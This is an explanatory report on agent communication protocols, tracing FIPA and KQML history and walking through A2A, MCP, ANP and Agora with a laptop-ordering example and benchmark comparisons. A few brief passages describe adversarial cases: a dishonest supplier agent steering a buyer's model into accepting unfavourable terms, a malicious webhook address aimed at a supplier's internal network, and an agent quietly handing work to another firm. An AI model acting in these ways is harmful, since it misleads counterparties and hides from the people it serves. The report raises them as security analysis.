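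Frank Dignum complained that commitments only shift the problem, because a commitment does not determine what an agent will do, and some institution has to make agents honour it. Amit Chopra replied that an agent's behaviour is up to its designer, and that imposing a sanction requires some way to tell that an agent has failed to comply. Both points seem right, since a commitment gives a buyer grounds for complaint if the seller doesn't deliver the laptops, but it doesn't ensure delivery.

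Chopra also described a practical timing problem. Suppose supplier A's agent withdraws its quote just as the purchasing agent accepts it, and the two messages cross. The buyer may conclude that supplier A owes it 40 laptops, while the supplier concludes that it owes nothing. Chopra had worked out rules for commitments meant to avoid such conflicts.

Statements of fact are harder to treat as commitments than promises are. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis argued that a statement "ought" to be true only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, which is not a personal obligation. They also doubted that commitment was enough, and suggested that some protocols need a notion of institutional power. For the laptop order, this would cover whether supplier A's agent had the authority to make the offer.

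Singh went further and advised researchers to stop looking for one general language. A price quote is a firm offer in most shops, but on a stock market it may only report the last trade. He proposed that each community define its own messages, using a common method for adding and refining them. This would let laptop dealers decide what a quote commits them to, but it would give up much of what a universal language was supposed to provide.

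### Why the standards faded

According to Jones and Artikis, FIPA asked in about 2001 or 2002 for approaches based on publicly accessible facts instead of mental states. Jones submitted one, but FIPA did not pursue it. Jones has a stake in this account, but the December 2002 standard is consistent with it, since it keeps the definitions based on belief and intention. In 2011, Chopra and colleagues described the impact of research on agent communication as "somewhat muted". In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) treat KQML and FIPA's language as history and repeat the criticism that they depend on internal states that other agents cannot see.

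The untestable definitions are a well-documented defect of the standards, but their effect on adoption is not well documented. JADE provided FIPA's message types but left out their formal meaning, which Chopra and colleagues presume was because it was hard to implement. Developers could therefore use the format and ignore the logic, so the definitions may not have put anyone off. Without them, however, FIPA's language offered fewer advantages over an ordinary message format.

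Labrou, Finin and Peng, working in the field at the time, complained instead that questions of meaning had "monopolized the debate" at the expense of practical issues that needed solving soon if the languages were to support robust systems. Two of the three had worked on KQML, so this was partly self-criticism. Naming, registration and authentication were among the unsettled issues, and a company would want at least authentication before letting an agent spend 50,000 euros. Chopra and colleagues add that software tools for the higher-level concepts, such as commitments, were still missing in 2011, so practitioners fell back on traditional methods.

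Other common explanations, such as the effort that shared vocabularies required, rely more on hindsight. That effort was a known problem. In 1994 Finin and colleagues expected there to be many ontologies, and FIPA's example of a "not-understood" message comes from an agent that doesn't recognise the other's ontology. But neither source measures the effort or identifies a project that gave up because of it.

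The case against heavy platforms is weaker. In Finin and colleagues' implementation, every agent needed a separate routing program, and each local group of agents typically had a facilitator as well. That is a lot of software for a simple request such as a price query, but the routers spared developers from making large changes to their existing programs.

Web services, which let one program call another over the internet using agreed message formats, offered a simpler alternative to agent languages. Dignum mentioned one such format, SOAP, when he said that supporters of agent languages had to show why transmitting information was not enough. His remark confirms that the languages had a competitor, but not that companies considered both and chose web services.

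Lack of demand is probably the best explanation, although this too is an inference. KQML's early users were research groups whose programs cooperated, and the researchers could settle what a message meant by talking to each other. Dignum thought a flexible language was worth its extra complexity mainly in open systems whose circumstances keep changing. Few companies then had software that could negotiate with an unfamiliar company's software, so few needed a public language for it. If lack of demand was the main reason, the decline of KQML and FIPA is weak evidence against using typed messages or public commitments now, when companies do have such software.

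## How does one agent hand work to another under today's main protocol?

FIPA defined messages by what their senders believed, which no outsider could check. A2A's more modest standard covers the progress of a piece of work. It has no equivalent of "propose" or "accept-proposal", and a message's role shows only which side sent it. The central unit is the task, which has an identifier, a current state and usually some output. A buyer can read all of these without knowing how the supplier's agent works.

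According to Ghumare, the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list a commercial product that still targeted that version in November. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agent that requests work the client and the agent that does it the server. In the laptop order, the purchasing agent is the client.

### Reading the Agent Card

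The purchasing agent first needs the supplier's web domain. A2A has no standard directory of agents, so the company has to take the domain from its own list of suppliers or from somebody's catalogue. The agent then fetches the file "/.well-known/agent-card.json" from that domain. A shortened card for the supplier might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Supplier sales agent",
  "description": "Quotes for and sells office computers.",
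  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/a2a/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/a2a/rest",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerToken": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
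  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "laptop-orders",
      "name": "Laptop quotes and orders",
      "description": "Quotes for business laptops and delivers in the EU.",
      "tags": ["laptops", "quotes", "orders"] }
  ]
}
```

The card is written in JSON, a text format for named values. Every field here except "securitySchemes" is compulsory.

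| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| name, description | What the agent is, in ordinary language |
| version | The supplier's own version number for the agent, separate from the protocol's |
| supportedInterfaces | Addresses in order of preference, each with a transport and a protocol version |
| capabilities | Optional features, here two ways of sending updates on long tasks |
| securitySchemes | How callers authenticate, here with a secret token |
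| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Formats the agent accepts and returns, here plain text and JSON |
| skills | What the agent offers, each with an identifier, name, description and search tags |

A full card would probably add "securityRequirements", a field specifying which of the listed schemes a caller must use. The specification's table of fields uses that name, but its sample card uses "security" instead. A client that followed the table would probably ignore the "security" field in a card copied from the sample.

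The supplier lists two transports, which A2A calls bindings. The first, JSON-RPC, sends the name of an operation and its inputs to a single address. The second, HTTP+JSON, gives each operation its own address. A2A also defines a third standard binding, gRPC, which uses a compact binary format. The client uses the first binding on the list that it supports, so a purchasing agent that supports only HTTP+JSON uses the supplier's second choice. It loses no functionality, because the bindings are functionally equivalent.

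The purchasing agent learns from the card that it needs a token, but not how to get one. A2A leaves that to a process outside the protocol. Two firms that have never traded would probably have to set up an account first, perhaps with an employee filling in a form, so the card alone would not be enough to connect to a new supplier. Once the agent has a token, it sends it with every request, and the supplier's server has to check it each time. The supplier can also give authenticated callers a fuller card, for example one listing skills that only trade customers may use.

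### Asking for a quote

The purchasing agent can now send its request. Over HTTP+JSON, it would look like this:

```http
POST /a2a/rest/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.supplier.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-TOKEN

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please quote for 40 business laptops, delivered by 1 March." }
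    ]
  }
}
```

The lines above the JSON give the address, the format, the protocol version and the token. A server must treat a request without a version line as version 0.3. In the message, the purchasing agent creates the "messageId". "ROLE_USER" means that the message comes from the client, even though no human user wrote it. The content is in "parts", and each part holds exactly one of four things: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data.

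The supplier's agent might reply:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-501",
    "contextId": "ctx-88",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "timestamp": "2026-12-07T10:15:00Z",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-002",
        "contextId": "ctx-88",
        "taskId": "task-501",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [ { "text": "Which keyboard layout do you need?" } ]
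      }
    }
  }
}
```

The supplier's agent has created a task and paused it to ask a question. The server always chooses the task's "id", and the client includes it to continue the same task. The "contextId" groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. The "status" holds the task's current state, the time the server recorded it, and a message explaining it.

The agent could also have replied with a message and no task, which suits a simple query such as whether the supplier stocks German keyboards. A2A allows an agent to send the same kind of message to clarify a request before it creates a task. Both replies have the same form, so the purchasing agent has to work out from the text whether it has received an answer or a question.

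### The states of a task

A task is always in one of nine states. Their full names begin with "TASK_STATE_", which the table omits.

| State | Kind | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | Active | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the request |
| WORKING | Active | It is checking stock and prices |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | Paused | It needs to know the keyboard layout |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | Paused | It needs permission to use the company's delivery booking system |
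| COMPLETED | Final | It has returned the quote |
| FAILED | Final | An error stopped it from producing a quote |
| CANCELED | Final | The company asked it to stop, and it did |
| REJECTED | Final | It has decided not to quote |
| UNSPECIFIED | Unknown | The state is missing or indeterminate |

To answer the question about keyboards, the purchasing agent sends another message with the "taskId" task-501 and the text "German layout". The task goes back to WORKING. When the quote is ready, the supplier's agent attaches it to the task as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output:

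```json
{
  "artifactId": "quote-1",
  "name": "Quote for 40 laptops",
  "parts": [
    { "data": { "quantity": 40, "unitPrice": 1200, "currency": "EUR" },
      "mediaType": "application/json" }
  ]
}
```

The specification defines the outer fields but nothing inside "data". Another supplier could write "price" instead of "unitPrice" and still comply, and this quote is valid even though it doesn't mention tax.

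The quote task is now COMPLETED and accepts no more messages, so the purchasing agent places the order by starting a second task. It keeps the same "contextId", leaves out the "taskId", and lists task-501 in a field called "referenceTaskIds" so that the supplier's agent can tell which quote it is accepting. The specification doesn't list every permitted move between states, but the two tasks might go like this:

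- **Quote:** SUBMITTED → INPUT_REQUIRED → WORKING → COMPLETED
- **Order:** SUBMITTED → WORKING → AUTH_REQUIRED → WORKING → COMPLETED

The second task pauses because the supplier's agent needs a credential to book a delivery slot in the company's own system. By default, the company has to provide the credential through a separate secure channel, not in an A2A message. If the request has passed through several agents, each of them could read a credential sent back along the same route. A purchasing agent that is working for another agent can put its own task into AUTH_REQUIRED and pass the request up until it reaches someone who can approve it. Ghumare adds that the pause grants no permission, and that the supplier's agent must not assume that a credential obtained for one pause covers later messages on the task.

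A lost connection could be more expensive. Suppose the purchasing agent sends the order and the connection drops before it gets a reply. The agent cannot tell whether the supplier received the order. If it resends the message, the supplier's agent may use the "messageId" to recognise the duplicate, but the specification doesn't require this, so the company could end up ordering 80 laptops for 96,000 euros. A careful client would use the ListTasks operation, new in version 1.0, to check whether the conversation already contains an order before resending.

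Cancelling the extra order might not work either. A2A requires the server to attempt the cancellation but doesn't guarantee success, and the server returns an error if the task has already reached a final state.

### Waiting for a long task

When the purchasing agent asked for a quote, the connection stayed open until the supplier's agent paused the task. By default, the call returns only when the task pauses or ends, unless the client sets "returnImmediately" to true. One passage of the specification requires the operation to return immediately in every case. The detailed rules for the setting contradict it, and Ghumare's guide follows those rules. He suspects that the default causes many of the timeouts people complain about, because holding the connection open works for a five-second answer but not for twenty minutes of research.

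Suppose the order task stays open for ten days, until the laptops arrive. The purchasing agent can follow it in three ways:

- **Polling:** it asks for the task's state at intervals. Asking once a minute takes 14,400 requests over ten days. Asking once an hour takes 240, but news can be an hour late.
- **Streaming:** it keeps a connection open, and the supplier's agent sends each change as it happens. This works well for a task of a few minutes, but a connection is unlikely to survive for ten days. After a break the client can subscribe again and receive the task's current state, though it may have missed messages in between.
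- **Push notifications:** it registers a web address, often called a webhook, and the supplier's server sends updates there. Neither side has to keep a connection open.

Push notifications fit the laptop order best, but both sides need to use them carefully. The supplier's server must try at least once to deliver each update but may give up after repeated failures, so an occasional poll is a sensible backup. The server may also deliver the same update twice, and a purchasing agent that paid on every "completed" notice could pay twice. Because the customer chooses the address to which the server sends requests, a malicious customer could register the address of a machine inside the supplier's own network. The specification therefore advises servers to refuse private addresses.

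The supplier's software also has to store the task for ten days. Ghumare warns that the standard Python toolkit keeps tasks in memory by default, so a restart would erase them unless the developer connects a database.

The specification separates messages from artifacts partly because messages can get lost. Under it, clients must not rely on messages for critical information, and the server decides which messages to keep in a task's history. If the supplier's agent sends a status message saying that the price will rise on Friday, a purchasing agent that is disconnected at the time may never receive it.

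### What opaque execution protects and hides

In all these exchanges, the purchasing agent has access only to what the supplier's agent sends. The A2A Protocol specification makes this a guiding principle called opaque execution. Under this principle, agents cooperate using the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, and do not have to share their plans or how their tools work.

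This protects trade secrets such as the price the supplier pays its distributor. It also lets the supplier change its warehouse database, or even have a clerk write the replies, without breaking the purchasing agent's code.

Opacity also benefits the buyer, because the supplier cannot look up the 50,000-euro limit. But A2A does not stop the purchasing agent from writing the limit in a message, so the agent and its harness must keep it secret.

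The drawback is that the purchasing agent has little information when something seems wrong. If the order task has been WORKING for three hours, the supplier's agent might be negotiating with a distributor or stuck. It could have passed the whole order to another firm's agent without telling the company. The purchasing agent also can't tell what the supplier's agent has stored about the conversation or who else will read it.

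Most of this also applies when a company orders laptops by email, and buyers manage by checking references, signing contracts and inspecting the goods. So opacity seems a reasonable default between firms with competing interests. The case for it is weaker when one company owns both agents, because it doesn't need secrecy between them, but that company can read both harnesses' logs without A2A.

An agent whose execution is opaque can still offer evidence. The supplier's agent could include a warehouse reservation number in its quote, and an employee of the company could check that number by phone. This would reveal nothing about the agent's model or tools.

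### MCP inside the supplier's agent

Before quoting, the supplier's agent had to check stock and prices. A2A doesn't cover how an agent does this, but agents commonly use MCP. MCP's specifications have dates instead of version numbers, and the current one, Model Context Protocol (2026), is dated 28 July 2026.

An MCP server is a program that gives access to some system, such as a warehouse database. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that sends requests to such servers. The supplier's agent is therefore a server when it deals with the purchasing agent through A2A, and its harness contains a client when it uses the warehouse through MCP. The Model Context Protocol specification lists three features that a server can offer:

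- **Tools** are functions that the model can ask to run, such as one that reserves laptops.
- **Resources** are data that the application can read, such as a price list.
- **Prompts** are reusable templates, such as standard instructions for drafting a quote.

A server can also ask the user for missing information through the client, a feature MCP calls elicitation. The July specification deprecates sampling, an older client feature that let a server use the client's model, and another that gave the server a list of the directories it could work in.

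For the laptop quote, the two protocols might fit together like this:

1. The purchasing agent's request arrives through A2A, and the supplier's harness passes the text to its model.
2. The harness gets a list of tools from the warehouse's MCP server with the request "tools/list" and gives it to the model.
3. The model asks to check the stock. The harness sends this to the MCP server as "tools/call", and the server replies that 52 laptops are available.
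4. The harness fetches the price list, a resource, with "resources/read".
5. The model asks to reserve 40 laptops, and the MCP server confirms the reservation.
6. The supplier's agent puts the price in an artifact and returns it through A2A.

The purchasing agent has access only to its own request and the artifact. If the supplier replaced MCP with direct database queries, the A2A exchange would stay the same.

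An error in the middle steps can still affect the buyer. The July specification requires results such as tool lists and resource contents to include "ttlMs", the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat them as fresh. If the price list has a value of 3,600,000, the supplier's harness can reuse its copy for an hour. If the supplier raises its prices during that hour, its agent could mistakenly quote the old price.

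The same release moved MCP from a stateful protocol to a "stateless core", as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that a client used to start with an exchange that set up a session. Now each request carries everything the server needs to process it, so a company can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer. The protocol no longer keeps a session, but the warehouse database still stores the reservation.

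A2A, by contrast, is built around a task that can last for days. This suits the usual division of labour, in which MCP handles short requests to tools and A2A handles longer work by another agent. The division isn't strict, because MCP also has an optional extension for tasks.

### Adding rules through extensions

A2A also relies on extensions for anything its core leaves out. A group of laptop dealers could write one that requires every quote to specify the currency, the tax treatment and an expiry date. It would work as follows:

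1. The dealers publish the extension under a web address that serves as its unique name and includes a version number.
2. The supplier lists that name on its Agent Card, under "capabilities", and marks the extension as required or optional.
3. The purchasing agent names the extension in a header called "A2A-Extensions" when it sends a request.
4. The supplier's agent adds the extra fields to the "metadata" of its quote, under the extension's name.

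If the extension is optional and the purchasing agent doesn't support it, the order goes ahead without the extra fields, and the company may again mistake a price without tax for the full price. If the extension is required, the supplier's agent must return an error to any client that doesn't declare support. This prevents the misunderstanding but turns away customers with simpler software.

If a change to an extension breaks compatibility, the extension needs a new name, and an agent must not fall back to an older version by itself. This prevents the two sides from applying different rules without noticing. Two groups of dealers could still publish rival extensions for the same purpose, and a buyer would then have to support both.

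MCP's extensions work similarly. The client and server negotiate which ones to use, and each extension has its own version number, separate from the specification's, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the July release.

### What changed from version 0.3

Version 1.0 renamed or moved many fields, so developers who follow a guide from 2025 will write messages that a program built only for 1.0 cannot read. Ghumare warns that his own early guide has this problem.

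| In an older guide | In version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Card at "/.well-known/agent.json" | Card at "/.well-known/agent-card.json" (already changed in 0.3) |
| A single "url" on the card | An ordered list, "supportedInterfaces" |
| The operation "message/send" | "SendMessage" |
| A text part with "kind": "text" as a label | The same part without "kind" |
| A file's "mimeType" and "fileWithBytes" | "mediaType" and "raw" |
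| "supportsAuthenticatedExtendedCard" on the card | "extendedAgentCard", under "capabilities" |

Version 1.0 also changed how an agent can respond. Server software for version 0.3 tolerated an agent that sent a quick message and then a series of task updates. In version 1.0, an agent must send either a single message or a task with updates. Mixing them causes an error that appears only when the agent runs. Ghumare calls this the most common problem in migrating an agent.

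An agent can support both versions by listing an interface for each on its card, but the two versions also have different card formats, which makes this harder in practice. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents a live service that returns a version 0.3 card at the standard address and keeps its version 1.0 card elsewhere. A purchasing agent that checked only the standard address and could read only the new format would not find a usable interface.

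Toolkits can handle much of this. Microsoft (2026) reported that code written with its Agent Framework needed only minor changes for version 1.0. But toolkits take time to support a new version. The JavaScript toolkit reached general availability for version 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification froze.

### What A2A leaves undefined

Two agents can follow every rule above and still disagree about the order. A2A cannot check whether a skill description is true. The supplier's card lists delivery in the EU, and it would be just as valid if the supplier delivered only in Germany. The supplier can sign its card, but a signature shows only who published the description. The protocol also has no shared vocabulary for skills. As Ghumare points out, matching a job to an agent still takes a model's judgement or a table that the developer maintains.

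The words of a request have no fixed meaning either. "Delivered by 1 March" could mean that the laptops reach the company's office by that date or that the supplier hands them to a courier by then. A client can attach a schema, which describes the fields it wants in the reply. In one example in the specification, a client asks for a list of support tickets this way. A schema could make the supplier's agent fill in a field called "deliveryDate", but it would not settle which event the date refers to.

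The state COMPLETED has a similar gap. It means that the task finished successfully, but the supplier's agent decides when to report it. One agent might report an order task as COMPLETED when the supplier accepts the order, another when the laptops leave the warehouse, and a third when they arrive. A purchasing agent that pays on completion would pay the first supplier before it ships the laptops.

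If the laptops arrive with the wrong keyboards, A2A gives the company little recourse. None of its eleven operations lets a client reject an artifact or dispute a result, and a completed task cannot be reopened. The purchasing agent can start a new task to complain, but the supplier's agent can reject it. Refunds and penalties depend on the contract between the two firms, and separate protocols handle payment.

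An extension could fill part of this gap by requiring each quote to be a public commitment and defining COMPLETED to mean that the laptops have arrived. Both agents would then have the same test for whether the supplier had kept its promise.

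## Why do rival protocols exist, and do agents need one at all?

A2A assumes that the company already knows the supplier's web domain, and it leaves it to optional extensions to define what a quote means. Some other protocols differ on these points. But many so-called agent protocols don't compete with A2A, because they connect different things. *InterSAGE* distinguishes several of these kinds of connection, and the table adds one for shopping.

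| What the protocol connects | Examples | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| An AI application and its tools or data | MCP | The supplier's agent checks the warehouse |
| Two agents | A2A, Agent Network Protocol, Agora, NLIP | The purchasing agent asks for a quote |
| An agent and its user's screen | AG-UI | A manager watches the purchasing agent's progress |
| A code editor and a coding agent | Agent Client Protocol | Not needed |
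| A buyer's AI application and a shop's checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol | The company pays for the laptops |

Protocols in different rows can work together, as MCP and A2A do in the laptop order. Most of the rivalry is between protocols in the second row. Some projects add a layer beneath these protocols. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) proposes a way to check an agent's identity and status before anyone contacts it, and leaves the work itself to protocols such as MCP and A2A.

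### Three protocols called ACP

The abbreviation "ACP" causes a lot of confusion, because three unrelated protocols share it:

- **Agent Communication Protocol:** IBM Research launched it in March 2025 so that agents could work with each other. A client fetches a list of agents from one web address and starts a job at another. It was a direct rival to A2A.
- **Agent Client Protocol:** Zed, which makes a code editor, launched it in August 2025 to connect editors with coding agents. Zed's *Agent Client Protocol* lists GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI among the compatible agents. Zed compares it to the Language Server Protocol, which opened up code editors to specialised tools.
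- **Agentic Commerce Protocol:** OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published it in September 2025. It covers the checkout when somebody buys through an AI application.

Cisco's Agent Connect Protocol has the same initials as IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, so *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) abbreviates them as "AConP" and "AComP".

IBM's protocol, ACP, no longer competes with A2A. Google announced A2A a month after IBM launched ACP, and the two projects merged that August. Blair and Segal (2025), writing for IBM and Google in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, say the teams "immediately saw alignment" in their approaches. Besen and Gutowska, in *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?*, report that the ACP team is winding down development and contributing its technology to A2A. Both designs used ordinary web requests and published descriptions of agents, so the rivalry probably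 arose because two companies worked on the same problem at the same time. The remaining rivals differ from A2A in more basic design choices.

### Finding strangers and negotiating with them

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) comes from an open-source community that wants any agent to be able to interact with any other. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the protocol into three layers. The lowest gives each agent a decentralised identifier, which other agents can verify without a central authority. The middle layer lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, and the top layer covers how they describe themselves and find each other.

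ANP offers two ways to find an agent. A domain can publish a list of all its agents at a standard address, which works for a buyer that knows the domain. Agents can also register with search services, which regularly fetch their descriptions and index them. If a good search service existed, the purchasing agent could find a laptop supplier that the company had never heard of.

The descriptions use JSON-LD, a form of JSON that can link terms to public definitions. A supplier could link "price" to a definition that excludes tax, which would prevent the misunderstanding over value added tax if both agents followed the link.

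ANP differs most from A2A in its middle layer. For the laptop order, a negotiation would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent describes in ordinary language what it needs and proposes a format for quotes.
2. The supplier's agent accepts, refuses or proposes a different format. They continue until they agree or give up.
3. Each side uses AI to write code that handles the agreed format.
4. The agents agree on test data and debug the code together.
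5. They exchange real quotes. If their requirements change, they negotiate again.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time and depends on how well AI writes code. They suggest that agents save the results and share them with others. They leave for further research how to reward agents for sharing and how to choose among competing results. If thousands of agents settled on the same result, they would in effect have created a standard without a committee. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) describes the negotiation layer as optional, so agents can also skip it.

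A2A and ANP differ in how a new customer first contacts a supplier. With A2A, the customer has to get the supplier's token by some route outside the protocol, whereas an ANP agent can sign its first request. This contrast is more useful than the one Yuan and colleagues draw, who say that ANP works across organisations while A2A targets communication inside one. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes A2A as working across organisational boundaries, and nothing in A2A's specification prevents that.

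AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, handles discovery and message delivery as separate services. Its directory holds descriptions of agents in a common format, so a buyer can search by skill. Its messaging layer, SLIM, delivers messages to a named agent or a group, and can encrypt them so the servers in between cannot read them. SLIM can carry A2A messages, so these two layers complement A2A more than they compete with it.

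### Agora and the cost of natural language

Agora takes negotiation further than ANP. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, start from three properties that they think no single message format can fully combine:

- **Versatility:** agents can exchange many kinds of message, in content and in format.
- **Efficiency:** running the agents and sending the messages costs as little as possible.
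- **Portability:** supporting the protocol takes as little programming as possible, for as many agents as possible.

A fixed format for bank data is efficient and fairly easy to support, but it covers only banking. Natural language covers almost anything and needs little programming, but a model has to read and write every message, which is expensive, and the messages can be ambiguous. Marro and colleagues use examples to argue that this trade-off exists, but they do not prove that it is unavoidable.

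Their solution lets agents choose a method according to how often they need a type of exchange. Frequent exchanges use conventional software, less frequent ones use structured data and code written by a model, and rare ones use natural language. Agents record each agreed format in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to support it. The document's identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from the text, so any change to the document changes the identifier. Each message includes the hash and at least one address where the recipient can download the document.

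In the first demonstration, a tour company's agent asks a weather agent for forecasts. They begin in natural language, then agree that each request will contain a place and a date, and that each reply will give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating this format and writing the code cost $0.043, while one exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average. The agreement therefore pays for itself on the third request, ignoring the small cost of running the code.

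The second demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 agents that provided services such as taxis and hotel rooms. They handled 1,000 random requests, using three language models. The total cost was $36.23 when the agents used only natural language and $7.67 with Agora. The gap widened during the run as agents reused each other's protocol documents.

These results reflect 2024 models and prices, and the set-up suited Agora well. A few assistants sent many of the requests, and all of the assistants used the same 15 services, so they had many chances to reuse a document. A network in which most requests were unusual would save less.

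Saving a few cents hardly matters on a 48,000-euro laptop order. Agora's lower cost matters more to a supplier that answers thousands of stock enquiries a day. A protocol document could still help the purchasing agent by fixing the meaning of a price, just as the weather agents fixed the unit of temperature. But *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) points out that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and defines no threat model. A dishonest supplier could propose a document under which silence counts as accepting a quote, and the buyer's model might agree to it.

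### The argument that MCP is enough

Some developers argue that agents don't need a separate protocol to deal with each other. The supplier could offer its sales agent as an MCP tool called "request_quote". The purchasing agent's harness probably supports MCP already, so the company wouldn't need new software. The tool's description could require a quantity and a delivery date as separate fields, which is more precise than the free-text request in the A2A example. For an order that takes a long time, the supplier could return a reference number and offer a second tool that reports progress.

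*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the usual objection, that MCP connects an agent to deterministic services while A2A connects two parties that both reason. People normally use MCP this way, but the protocol doesn't require it, and a tool can use a language model.

A more radical version of the argument is that agents don't need MCP either. Marro and colleagues note that a language model can use a program's interface with little or no training if it is given a description of the interface in ordinary language. The purchasing agent could read the documentation for the supplier's existing ordering system, or fill in the order form on the supplier's website.

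Chang and colleagues reply that imitating a person on a web page is inefficient and error-prone, and they expect the practice to be temporary. However, they are promoting an alternative, and models have improved since they wrote in 2025. A few wasted minutes would matter little for one order of 40 laptops, but there would be more reason to avoid web pages if an agent compared 500 suppliers every morning.

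Supporters of agent-to-agent protocols usually give three reasons for having one, and they are not equally good.

**Long tasks.** Suppliers can build their own progress tools, but these may have different names and report different stages. The purchasing agent's model could probably interpret them all, but a fixed payment rule in its harness, written for the stage "delivered", would fail if another supplier used "closed". A2A gives every supplier the same list of states, though suppliers may still interpret COMPLETED differently.

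An MCP tool that needs to ask its caller a question can return "Which keyboard layout?" as its result, but the supplier then has to connect the answer to the original request itself. MCP's elicitation feature can carry questions, but it is meant for asking a user. A2A has a state for waiting on the caller's answer and keeps the question and answer in one task.

Letting partners hide how their agents work is a weak reason to prefer A2A, because an MCP tool hides its workings equally well. But agreed signals matter more when the workings are hidden, since a buyer that can't look inside the supplier's agent depends on what that agent reports.

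So the case for A2A rests mainly on shared conventions, and MCP could adopt them too. MCP's optional tasks extension is a step in that direction. A company whose own agents exchange short requests could reasonably use MCP alone. A buyer with many suppliers needs them all to report progress in the same way, but they could do that under either protocol.

### Building the same system twice

Predoaia and colleagues tested the argument in July 2026 by building the same system with each protocol. In the system, four agents turn a written description into a formal model. For example, a description of a library becomes a model of its books and authors. A coordinator sends the description to an agent that writes the model. Another agent then checks the syntax, and a fourth uses a language model to check the content. If either check finds a fault, the writing agent tries again, up to a set limit. In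 the MCP version, each agent is a server with a single tool.

| Measure | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination mechanism used | 4 | 10 |
| Stages in handing over one piece of work | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements fully met, out of seven | 5 | 6 |

Both protocols met the requirements for finding agents, sending multipart messages, following progress, working across programming languages and controlling access, but only partly met the one for tracing work across agents. MCP did not meet the requirement for multi-turn conversations, because its core has no built-in way to track a task or a conversation.

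The study shows that agents can coordinate through MCP, and that one team needed 51 per cent more code to do the same job with A2A. It can't show that A2A always takes more code. Some of the extra code supports features that this job barely used. None of the agents asked a question, so Predoaia and colleagues used the specifications to judge the protocols' support for questions. Adding task tracking to the MCP version and counting the lines again might give a fairer comparison of effort.

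The count of stages also depends on definitions, since finding the other agent is included for A2A but not for MCP. To check that both systems worked, the team ran 30 descriptions through them, but it did not compare speed or accuracy. Every agent belonged to the same team, so the test provides little evidence about agents with competing interests, such as a buyer's and a supplier's. Predoaia and colleagues present the results as design observations and make no general claim that either protocol is better.

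### Speed and cost in other tests

Dobrovolskyi (2026) measured speed and cost in *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, running 30 questions about open-source software five times on each of three systems. These included a single agent with four MCP tools and a coordinator that used A2A to send work to four specialist agents. On simple questions, the single agent took 8.9 seconds on average and the A2A system took 19.8. On complex ones, the single agent took 51.8 seconds and the A2A system took 45.1. The A2A system also used about a third as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on complex questions, and cost 39 per cent less.

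However, this compares one agent with a team of five as much as it compares two protocols. The single agent had to reread a growing list of tool results, while each specialist read only its own. Predoaia and colleagues showed that a team can also run on MCP, so the saving on complex questions probably comes from dividing the work.

*The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) isolated the protocols better by measuring only the exchange before work starts, in which one agent learns what the other can do. The times below are medians of 50 runs on a simulated connection with a 50-millisecond round trip.

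| Protocol | First contact | Repeat contact | Tokens per listed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, before the July 2026 version | 230 ms | 230 ms | 78 |
| MCP, July 2026 version | 122 ms | 7 to 64 ms | 78 |
| A2A | 61 ms | 2 ms | 24 |
| IBM's ACP | 62 ms | 7 ms | 107 |

Older MCP needs three round trips and A2A needs one, which explains most of the difference. An agent that contacted 200 suppliers one after another would spend about 46 seconds on introductions with older MCP and 12 with A2A. Reading the descriptions matters more as they get longer. The description of an MCP server with 200 tools takes up 15,618 tokens, compared with 4,891 for an A2A card with 200 skills. The A2A card is shorter partly because an MCP entry also specifies the tool's inputs and outputs.

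Varshney also found that the two protocols check versions differently. An A2A client accepted a card that claimed protocol version 99.0.0 and completed its task. MCP clients rejected a server with an invented version within about four milliseconds. A2A leaves this check to the server that receives each request, so a real mismatch would appear only once the work began.

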